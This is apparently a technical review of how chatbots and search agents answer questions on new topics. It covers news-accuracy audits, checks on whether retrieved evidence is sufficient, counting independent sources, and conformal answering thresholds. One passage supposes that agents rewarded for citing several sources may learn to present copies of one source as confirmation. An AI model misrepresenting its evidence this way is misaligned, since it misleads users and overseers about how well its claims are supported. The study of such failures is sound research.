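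To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story in any way. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. This standard is generous to search engines, because one good link is enough to pass even if the user never opens it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories they covered, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs. DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links.

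These averages combine stories from eight months, so they don't show whether the newest stories caused more errors. NPR also judged the answers against fact-checks from NewsGuard, so someone had already investigated each story. The first hours after a false report, when no correction exists, are harder.

The test is also limited because all 30 questions concerned false stories. A chatbot that denied every surprising claim would have scored 100%, but it would also have told users on 3 January that the United States had not captured Maduro. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" and "Why did the US invade Venezuela?" have the same form, and only current evidence shows which one has a true premise. An audit of recent topics should therefore mix true and false stories of about the same age.

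The BBC-based study comes closer to this. It gave four models 100 questions each in which one detail of a real story was wrong. One question, about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, asked who the six survivors were and included a description that the article had applied to the nine victims. The models scored 88 to 96% on ordinary questions from the same four days, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 46% and GPT-5 19%.

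Detecting the false detail and choosing the right answer were partly separate skills. Claude detected 78% of the errors but often still chose a wrong option, while Grok detected only 59% and did better overall. The altered questions are subtler than NPR's and all in English, so they are better evidence that high scores on recent news can hide a weakness than of how often that weakness affects real users.

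The ordinary scores also somewhat overstate how well the systems perform. When the researchers removed the answer options on one day in April, average accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points. BBC reports are also easy to find through search engines, although the BBC restricts some AI companies' access. Obscure local reports would probably be harder to find. LiveNewsBench also uses prominent events, so its high scores call for the same caution.

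A May 2026 audit by the start-up Forum AI covered more than 3,100 questions but is less informative about recency. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The questions were about politics, healthcare and foreign affairs, so an error could concern last week's poll or a law from 2010. Forum AI also used its own model to grade the answers, and a grader that relies on old facts can mark a correct, recent answer as wrong.

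Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used a better design for finding outdated answers. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how staff asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and judged, among other things, whether the answers were current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report on the results, lists some of the errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, which had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.

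These facts were easy to find, so a shortage of sources can't explain the errors. The systems either didn't search or didn't use what they found. Their answers also varied from day to day. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Asked for the year, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The Tow Center argues that the models decide inconsistently whether to search, which would explain the changing answers, but random variation in their wording could also produce them.

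At least one wrong figure came from current sources. On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the year's total up to and including 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August, an error that a novelty detector wouldn't catch.

In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online, before and after publishing its articles about them. The subjects included AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes. Several models gave misinformation at both stages.

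This test comes closest to an experiment on thin documentation, because a reliable page appears between the two questions. If a chatbot then corrects itself and cites that page, the earlier error probably came from a lack of good sources. If it stays wrong, the page may not have reached its search index yet, or the system may have found the page and ignored it. Other outlets may publish in the meantime, so an improvement wouldn't always be due to Full Fact. The test also covers only claims that fact-checkers chose to write about, so it can't show how often chatbots are wrong about recent topics in general. Repeating each question an hour, a day and a week after publication would show how long a chatbot takes to adopt a correction, and therefore how long a warning about a new topic should stay in place.

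## Requiring more evidence before an answer is written

When a detector marks a topic as new, the system can hold back its answer until it has enough evidence to pass a test. A basic test checks whether the retrieved text answers the question. A stricter one also counts the independent sources that support the answer.

### Does the retrieved text contain an answer?

Text can be relevant to a question without answering it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the 404 "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage about mistyped addresses and moved pages is relevant but doesn't answer the question, while one that names CERN, the European physics laboratory, does.

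In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this distinction into a label. Text is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

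Assigning the label requires only the question and the text, so a system can apply it to a question that nobody has answered yet. Text labeled sufficient can still be false. For example, a passage that repeats the story about room 404 counts as sufficient, even though Robert Cailliau, who worked on the early web at CERN, says the story is a myth.

To test automatic labelling, people first labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with them in 93% of cases. With so few pairs, the true rate could be about five points higher or lower. Joren and colleagues also recorded how models answered these questions:

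| Model | Sufficient text: right | Sufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: right | Insufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Only 52 of the questions had insufficient text, so one answer changes a figure by about two percentage points. On three larger question sets, Joren and colleagues found that the stronger models were right much more often despite insufficient text, in 35 to 62% of cases. They remembered the answer, guessed between two options or filled a small gap in the text. When the text was insufficient, all four models in the table were right least often on FreshQA, the set with time-sensitive questions. That fits the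 idea that memory helps less on new topics, although the sets also differ in other ways.

Giving a model insufficient text may also be worse than giving it none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. The comparison is uneven because the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the search found too little text.

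### Combining the label with confidence

Withholding every answer that has insufficient text would discard many correct ones. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label with the model's own confidence in a logistic regression, a simple formula for estimating a probability:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·c + d·s)))

Here c is the confidence score, and s is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if it is not. Fitting the formula to questions with known answers gives the values of a, b and d. The system withholds a draft if the estimated chance that the draft is wrong is too high.

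To get a confidence score from the commercial models, the researchers asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For the open models, they sampled 20 answers and repeatedly asked the model whether those answers were correct. They used a smaller model than Gemini for the sufficiency label to save computation.

The combination raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10% compared with confidence alone. Gemma gained over 10% on HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions, when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on the same set when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, a harder set, the fitted value of d for Gemma was zero, so the label added nothing.

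Training a model to decline was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained a Mistral model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to some questions that came with too little text to answer them. The model then declined 2.2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8% before training.

### The same check on search agents

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, tested the label on agents that search in several steps. They paired each answerable question with an unanswerable copy, made by deleting a necessary fact from the document collection. They also dropped questions that their models could answer from memory, so the test imitates a topic that is new to the model reasonably well.

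The table gives results for 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the datasets. A right decision is a correct answer to an answerable question or a refusal to answer an unanswerable one.

| System | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions answered | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, a model trained to search | 93.9% | 90.4% | 38.2% |
| Search-R1 with the sufficiency label | 40.5% | 5.2% | 78.0% |
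| HALT, which stops after verifying every expected fact | 6.6% | 1.9% | 52.0% |
| CERTIFY, Zhang and Sun's system | 44.3% | 8.2% | 78.7% |

Adding the label doubled the share of correct decisions, but the agent then answered fewer than half of the answerable questions. The equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions favours cautious systems, since a system that declined every question would score 50%.

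CERTIFY breaks a question into the facts it requires. To find out which of two films came out first, for example, it searches for each release date separately and answers only if it finds both. When it declined, it correctly named the deleted fact in 87.6% of the cases that Zhang and Sun could trace. A user can act on a named missing fact more easily than on a bare refusal. The method took about 17 model calls per question, while Search-R1 took four.

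### Why a new claim needs more sources

A sufficiency label treats one page as enough if that page answers the question. Whether one page should be enough depends on how likely the claim was beforehand, which is easiest to calculate with odds. Odds of 4:1 mean that a claim is four times as likely to be true as false, or 80% likely. Each independent source changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(source reports the claim if true) / P(source reports the claim if false)

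Suppose each independent source is four times as likely to report a true claim as a false one, so each report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. Suppose also that those odds start at 4:1 for an established claim and 1:4 for a new one.

| Independent sources | Established claim | New claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4:1 (80%) | 1:4 (20%) |
| 1 | 16:1 (94%) | 1:1 (50%) |
| 2 | 64:1 (98%) | 4:1 (80%) |
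| 3 | 256:1 (99.6%) | 16:1 (94%) |

The new claim needs three sources to reach the level that the established claim reaches with one. If two of the three pages copy the other, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. Each copy therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the odds stay at 1:1, a probability of 50%.

These numbers are invented, and real sources vary. If the sources were weaker and each only doubled the odds, the new claim would need six of them. Some new claims are likely from the start, such as a report that a scheduled election took place yesterday, so the starting odds should depend on what the claim says as well as its date.

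An agent system can also produce duplicate evidence itself. If three agents each summarize the same page, the system has three reports but only one source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) argues that support for a claim should grow with new information, not with the number of agents or reports.

### Counting origins instead of pages

Copies are common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The real share is higher, because many of the matching articles were outside the sample. Most copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or syndication.

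They then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation, using 80 false claims about invented people. Because the people were invented, the reports were almost the only evidence available to the models. The table shows how many claims each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
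| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The increases for the two Gemini models could be due to chance, but both accepted most of the claims after a single report. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently followed the note about copies. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models, so the result may not hold for the strongest current agents.

Removing copies before the model reads them is more dependable than warning it. In a test on real articles with inserted claims, showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut the share of false claims it accepted from about 60% to 9%. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

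A detector that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues also checked for new names, since an independent reporter usually mentions people and places that the earlier report left out. This check worked well on the models' rewrites but recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that drew on the same source.

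Correct answers can also cite several pages that go back to one origin. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 runs of Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant in which the answer had passed an automatic check, and found this in 33.2% of them.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model to check answers for a relevant citation, a second source, independent origins and any conflict between sources, then assess how each answer handles agreement or conflict. When they used these judgements to train another model, the share of its answers that passed the first four checks rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. The retrieved documents stayed the same, so the improvement came from better use of them.

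### Primary documents and contradicting evidence

Newsrooms have long had a two-source rule, and Metales and colleagues note that it counts independent sources, not publications. In the odds example, two sources raise the new claim's probability to only 80%, while a single source raises the established claim's to 94%. A system could therefore count sources as newsrooms do but vary the number it requires by topic.

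Wikipedia's guideline on medical claims puts more weight on the type of source. It recommends reviews of the research, medical textbooks and statements from expert bodies, and discourages relying on a single study. A promising first trial often looks less impressive after others repeat it, regardless of how many news stories covered it.

The common advice to prefer primary documents, such as a court judgment, a dataset or an official notice, suits claims about what those documents record. A court judgment is the best evidence of what the court decided, and a trial report of what that trial found. A review is better evidence of whether a drug works in general, because that question is broader than the findings of one trial. Similarly, a statement from the phone maker shows the company's position on the battery, but an independent laboratory's measurements would be better evidence of whether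 it overheats.

An agent also has to search for evidence against a claim. If a contradicting source divides the odds by 4, one independent test that finds normal temperatures lowers the odds of a claim with three confirmations from 16:1 to 4:1. An agent that only searches for "battery overheating" may never find that test. Even if it does, it may not give up the claim, since *DoGBench* (2026) cites research showing that language models have trouble retracting a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it.

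### When to stop searching

An agent that decides for itself when to stop searching may stop as soon as it finds support for its first guess. *DoGBench* reports that on an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, trained search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Another project, CaRT, found that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking for the decisive fact.

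Models differ greatly in how often they stop searching too early. On 100 tasks from the XBench-DS benchmark, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* counted 75 cases of premature stopping for GPT-5-mini and one for MiroThinker-30B. But searching longer isn't enough if the agent keeps writing ineffective queries, which was MiroThinker's most common fault on BrowseComp.

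Deciding when to stop searching is hardest when an agent has found nothing. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist." Its benchmark requires agents to compile complete lists, such as every country that meets certain conditions. Some agents stopped too early, while others added doubtful items to avoid missing any.

A workable rule needs an evidence target and a search limit, both set before the search begins. For a new topic, the developer might require three independent sources for each important claim and at least one search for contradicting evidence. The agent would stop when it met those conditions, or after five consecutive searches that found no new independent source. These numbers are illustrative, and a developer would have to tune them on past questions.

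### Evidence checks in agents that write reports

A long report contains many claims, so one label for the whole collection of documents is too coarse. Joren and colleagues developed their label for questions with short answers and note that their work leaves a gap for summaries. Some agents from 2026 include a related check. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), one agent collects evidence and marks the collection as complete before another begins to write. The writing agent has no web access and must take its facts from that collection.

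*IntrAgent* (2026) describes a literature-review agent with a sufficiency check that developers can make stricter or looser. The loose version accepts evidence that covers most of the key information, even if a few supporting details are missing. A novelty detector could switch the agent to a stricter check when a topic is new.

Without an effective check, agents may fill gaps in the evidence with unsupported claims. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* examined 100 reports from each of two systems. GPT-5 judged that 25 reports from Open Deep Research and 80 from Step-DeepResearch contained claims that the retrieved sources didn't support.

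Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether asking for more evidence helps. They wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and added documents supporting it to the agents' search results. With one such document, an average of 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with none without it. Adding more documents had little further effect.

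The researchers then told one agent, DeerFlow, to treat retrieved information as unverified until it found corroboration, and to support important claims with primary or independent sources. Depending on the language model, the share of reports with the false conclusion fell from 60–76% to 37–57%. An extra agent that checked the finished report brought it to 20–58%. Using both methods worked best for two models, but was worse than either alone for the third.

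This test was demanding because the default set-up planted three false documents, so an agent looking for corroboration could find another false one. It still shows that telling an agent to corroborate claims doesn't guarantee that it will do so properly. False documents that arrived just before the final writing stage affected 85.5% of reports, about twice the share affected by false documents present from the start, so late additions need the same checks as earlier evidence.

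### Harm from extra documents

Requiring more sources also gives the model more text to read, which can make its answers worse. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered one model's scores by 30 to 40% compared with no documents. Training on similar examples reduced the drop to 10%. The documents didn't contain the answers, so the model had to rely on memory, as in the removed-evidence experiment with BrowseComp. The result is less informative about new topics, because the model has little knowledge of them to recall.

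Passages that resemble the correct one hurt a model's answers more than random passages do. In *UNREAL* (2026), the correct passage was always present, but other passages retrieved by a search lowered scores more than the same number of random ones. The difference grew as the researchers added more passages. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) likewise found that models reasoned for longer and became less accurate as the distracting text became more similar to the question.

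A few such documents may be enough to do harm. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to different parts of its input. Making 10 of 100 distracting documents closely misleading cut attention on the correct document by 76%, though attention is only an indirect measure of whether the answer will be right. Length can also be harmful in itself, and *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) offers this as a reason why adding documents often stops helping or lowers performance.

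These results support collecting many sources but writing from few. In Zhang and Sun's tests, answers were correct 80.0% of the time when the model read only the minimal set of passages CERTIFY selected, and 56.7% when it read everything retrieved. Part of the difference may come from the chain of facts leading to the answer, which CERTIFY also gave the model. An agent can apply the same idea by leaving out copies and keeping one page for each independent origin, along with any credible contradicting evidence.

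### Missing sources and the cost of waiting

An agent searching on Sunday will not find three independent sources for the phone battery, however long it searches. If the system still rewards agents for citing several sources, they may learn to present copies of one source as confirmation. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by calculating the highest score an honest answer could get from the available documents. When all the support has one origin, a score above that limit is a sign that the judge made a mistake or the agent presented false corroboration. When it cannot find independent sources, the agent should stop and name what is missing, which here is an independent temperature test.

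Waiting for that test could be dangerous if the battery really does overheat. A precaution is worthwhile when

p > C / L

where p is the probability that the claim is true, C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent. If not charging the phone overnight costs a hundredth as much as the damage it could prevent, a probability above 1% justifies it. The single complaint, at 50% in the odds example, is therefore more than enough for that advice, but not for a report that states as fact that the phone is defective.

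## Setting a higher answering threshold for new topics

When an agent has searched as far as it can and still has little evidence, the system has to decide whether to give the answer it has drafted. An answering threshold tuned on familiar topics can let through too many errors on new ones, so a developer may want a higher threshold for topics that a novelty detector marks as new. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studied an early version of this problem, in which a system trained on one kind of question also receives another kind.

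### A system trained on Wikipedia questions

Kamath and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answers each question by picking out words from the passage. They tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from another dataset, such as one about news articles or one of trivia. The system could decline any question, and the goal was to answer as many as possible while getting 80% of its answers right.

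When the model had to answer every question, it answered 81% correctly on SQuAD but only 18 to 48% on the five other datasets. Declining every unfamiliar question would therefore have avoided many errors but also lost many correct answers.

The simplest confidence score is the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. These probabilities were lower for unfamiliar questions, but still too high. Answers with a score of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on familiar questions from SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the other datasets. To reach 80% accuracy on the mixture, a single threshold has to be high enough to offset the wrong answers to unfamiliar questions, so it also withholds many correct answers to familiar ones.

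### A second model that predicts errors

The researchers addressed this with a calibrator, a second model that estimates whether the first model's answer is right. The calibrator used only seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third dataset, chosen to represent the unfamiliar questions a developer can foresee. The unfamiliar test questions came from a dataset neither model had seen. The table gives averages over all 20 ways of choosing the two extra datasets.

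| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that separates SQuAD from other questions | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| The model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with the model also trained on the third dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
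| Best possible score for this model | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 7.8 points, and training it without any unfamiliar examples still gave about 70% of that gain. The third dataset helped most when it resembled the test questions. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web page snippets, each helped with the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

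Leaving out passage length cut the calibrator's coverage to 51.7%. Passage lengths differ greatly between the datasets, so the calibrator probably used length partly to identify which dataset a question came from. An agent system would need other inputs for this, such as the signs of novelty described earlier in the model and the sources.

The detector in the first row did worst because it estimates only whether a question is unfamiliar and can't pick out the unfamiliar questions that the model would answer correctly. A system that uses only a novelty detector to decide what to answer has the same limitation.

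The 80% average also conceals a large difference between the two kinds of question:

| Confidence score | Right, familiar questions | Right, unfamiliar questions | Share of answers on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 92.5% | 58.0% | 38.4% |
| Calibrator | 89.1% | 59.6% | 32.4% |

Combining these shares with the coverage figures shows that the improvement came from the familiar questions. With the calibrator, the system answered roughly 76% of these instead of 59%, while it answered about 36 or 37% of the unfamiliar ones with or without it. Users with unfamiliar questions still got a wrong answer about four times in ten, although the system as a whole met its target.

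Some of the answers counted as errors were acceptable. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident errors on TriviaQA by a system whose calibrator had trained on NewsQA. In 62 of them, the model had given a valid alternative answer or chosen slightly different words from the passage. Even so, an accuracy target set across all questions poorly protects people who ask about new topics.

### What has changed since 2020

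BERT received the right passage with almost every question, so unlike an agent system, it never had to find evidence or recall a fact. "Unfamiliar" meant only a different style of question or text.

Kamath and colleagues also knew which questions they had trained BERT to answer. Developers of today's models can't easily list every familiar topic, so they first need a novelty detector to separate new questions from familiar ones.

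The calibrator has remained useful. Joren and colleagues' logistic regression, which combines a model's confidence with a label for sufficient evidence, is a calibrator with more useful inputs. The model's own probability also remains a common starting point. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) calls it a "simple yet strong baseline" but finds the same weakness. For a model trained on SQuAD, the error averaged over all levels of coverage was 6.7 out of 100 on SQuAD and 46.7 on other datasets.

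The wording of a prompt can also change a language model's confidence scores, even when the questions stay the same. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for the small model Qwen3-4B with an ordinary prompt, and 7.3% of the answers above it were wrong. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 20.3% of the answers above the same threshold were wrong. Resetting the threshold for the new prompt reduced errors to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Each document an agent retrieves also changes its prompt, so its scores may shift in a similar way.

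### Why one threshold fails

Suppose a developer wants 90% of a system's answers to be right and sets the threshold at 0.7. Answers above 0.7 are right 95% of the time on familiar topics and 80% of the time on new ones. If 10% of these answers concern new topics, the overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%

The system seems to meet its target, although one in five of its answers about new topics is wrong. If the share of new topics rises to 40%, accuracy becomes

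0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%

The system now misses its target, though neither the model nor the threshold has changed. The average is exactly 90% when one third of questions are about new topics, and any larger share pushes it below the target. A big news event could push the share past one third within a day, because many people ask about the same new topic at once.

A separate threshold for each class avoids this problem. The table, again with invented numbers, compares four rules on 1,000 answers with scores above 0.7, of which 600 are about familiar topics and 400 about new ones.

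| Threshold (familiar / new) | Familiar topics: right / given | New topics: right / given | All topics: right / given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 570 / 600 (95%) | 320 / 400 (80%) | 890 / 1,000 (89%) |
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 343 / 350 (98%) | 184 / 200 (92%) | 527 / 550 (96%) |
| 0.7 / 0.9 | 570 / 600 (95%) | 184 / 200 (92%) | 754 / 800 (94%) |
| 0.6 / 0.9 | 615 / 660 (93%) | 184 / 200 (92%) | 799 / 860 (93%) |

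Raising the threshold to 0.9 for every topic brings accuracy on new topics above 90%, but it also withholds 250 answers on familiar topics, most of them right. Raising it only for new topics keeps those 250 answers. In the last row, the developer also lowers the threshold for familiar topics, where accuracy was already above 90%, and gains another 60 answers. Accuracy is still above 90% for both classes, so the average stays above 90% whatever the mix of topics.

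People who ask about new topics lose half of their answers under the higher threshold, including 136 correct ones. Someone then has to handle the withheld questions.

Salem and colleagues tested a real version of this example on 1,172 school science questions from ARC Challenge, a test unrelated to the ARC Prize games. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard, set a threshold on an equal mix, and then raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half. They wanted an error rate of at most 10%, and counted how often the rate exceeded that limit over 500 random splits of the data.

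| Model | One threshold | One threshold per group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% of trials | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 11% |

With one threshold, Qwen3-4B's average error rate was 9.9%, just under the limit, so reporting only the average would have hidden the failures. Separate thresholds helped Gemma less because its confidence scores distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers.

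The test was partly circular because the researchers used each model's own confidence to decide which questions were hard. When they used another model's confidence instead, the failure rate with one threshold was 31% for Qwen3-4B, 36% for Llama and 39% for Gemma, so the effect doesn't depend on the circular definition. But these groups differ in difficulty, and a new topic can be easy to answer if the evidence is good.

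Separate thresholds can also be too cautious. Qwen3-4B's error rate under separate thresholds was only 3.4%, so the system probably withheld many correct answers. Salem and colleagues' full method, which is meant to protect every group at once, reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% even when the mix of questions had not changed.

### Choosing a threshold by conformal prediction

In the invented example, the developer knew how accurate the answers were above each threshold. In practice, developers have to estimate this from a limited number of test questions. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, uses such a sample to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee.

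The developer first collects n calibration questions with known answers that were not part of the model's training. Each question receives a score that is high when its correct answer looks unlikely to the model. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The developer sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

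Here α is the accepted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

For each later question, the system keeps every candidate answer with a score at or below the threshold. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that the village church burned down in 1743, 20% for 1768 and 20% for 1801. The scores are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 leaves only 1743, and a threshold of 0.8 leaves all three years. The system could answer when one candidate remains and decline otherwise.

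The guarantee is

P(the correct answer is among those kept) ≥ 1 − α

If the new question is of the same kind as the 99 calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model, however bad, because a bad model just keeps more candidates.

Language models can produce candidate answers by responding to the same question several times. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses conformal prediction to select among them and to decide whether to answer at all.

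However, the guarantee covers the whole set of candidates, which isn't what a reader of a single answer needs. Suppose the correct answer is among the candidates for 90 of 100 questions, but only 40 questions leave a single candidate. If all ten misses are among those 40, only 75% of those single answers are right. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) argues that a practical system should control the error rate among the answers it returns. Its method estimates that rate at each threshold, adds a safety margin based on sample size, and chooses the loosest threshold that meets the target. Salem and colleagues use the same principle.

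### How novelty breaks the guarantee

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. Random samples from one pool of questions satisfy this. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) split test sets at random, set a threshold on one half to produce a chosen abstention rate, and applied it to the other half. The actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the chosen one on average.

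Questions on a new topic come from a different pool. If a model is less accurate on last week's events, the scores for those questions tend to be high, and more than 10% of them exceed the threshold.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the effect on data unrelated to language. They used 1,503 NASA measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections and predicted a range of values for each one. The ranges were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time when the test data came from the same pool as the calibration data, but only 82.2% of the time when the researchers chose test data with a different mix of conditions.

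Because the guarantee is an average, it can also fail for one class of questions even when the mix stays the same. If 90% of questions are familiar, a system could keep the correct answer for 95% of those and only 45% of the new ones, and the average would still be 90%. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) tested for such differences in biographies from which the system had removed doubtful claims. With one threshold for everyone, the biographies' reliability varied with the monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page, the measure of popularity that Mallen and colleagues used. A method designed to maintain the guarantee across different kinds of prompt stayed close to its target for both popular and obscure people.

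*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly tunes its thresholds on a separate set of questions, but doesn't claim that the resulting error rate will hold under distribution shift, such as when questions are unfamiliar.

### Calibrating each class separately

An obvious repair is to calibrate each class on its own examples. Questions about new topics then only have to be exchangeable with other questions about new topics. The difficulty is the number of examples, as the formula for k shows when α = 0.1:

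| Calibration questions in the class (n) | (n + 1) × 0.9 | k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.1 | 9 | none, because there are only 8 scores |
| 9 | 9.0 | 9 | the largest score |
| 19 | 18.0 | 18 | the 18th smallest score |
| 99 | 90.0 | 90 | the 90th smallest score |

With fewer than nine examples, the threshold is infinite. The system would have to keep every possible answer, so in practice it would decline every question in the class. With exactly nine, one unusual example determines the threshold.

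Controlling the error rate among the answers given takes more examples. If a system makes no errors in m calibration answers, the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

This falls below 10% only when m is at least 29. A single error raises the number further. Salem and colleagues found the same obstacle when they moved Llama 3.1 8B from a harder test, MMLU-Pro, to the school science questions and calibrated it only on examples from the new test:

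| Labelled examples from the new test | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 27.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% |
| 250 | 68.2% |
| 500 | 70.4% |

With the old threshold, the system answered 28.8% of questions, because a threshold set on hard questions is too strict for easier ones. A shift can make a system decline too often as well as too rarely.

Even large samples leave some risk. In the science test with no change in the mix, the error rate for Qwen3-4B exceeded 10% in about 11% of trials, more than the 5% the method allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the size of the calibration set, about 586 questions. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this risk as separate from the quality of the confidence scores, because a small sample can lead to a bad threshold even when the scores are good.

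A topic that has just emerged has few calibration questions, but a more serious problem is that each question needs a known answer. On the Sunday after the phone goes on sale, nobody knows whether the battery overheats, and collecting more questions about the phone won't help until someone has tested it.

A developer can set the threshold using a broader class of questions, such as last year's questions about products in their first week on sale. There could be hundreds of these, and they now have settled answers. The developer would have to rerun each one using only the pages that existed at the time and a model trained before the product's launch. The resulting threshold would be valid if this week's new products resemble last year's. That is a weaker assumption than assuming new topics resemble familiar ones, but a surprising event could still violate it.

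Salem and colleagues handle small groups in a related way, by applying the threshold of a larger group that contains them. If that larger group is all questions, the system may again use one threshold for both familiar and new topics.

### Reweighting the calibration questions

Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a repair that doesn't need separate classes. It gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new data. The weight of an example x is

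w(x) = probability of x in the new data / probability of x in the calibration data

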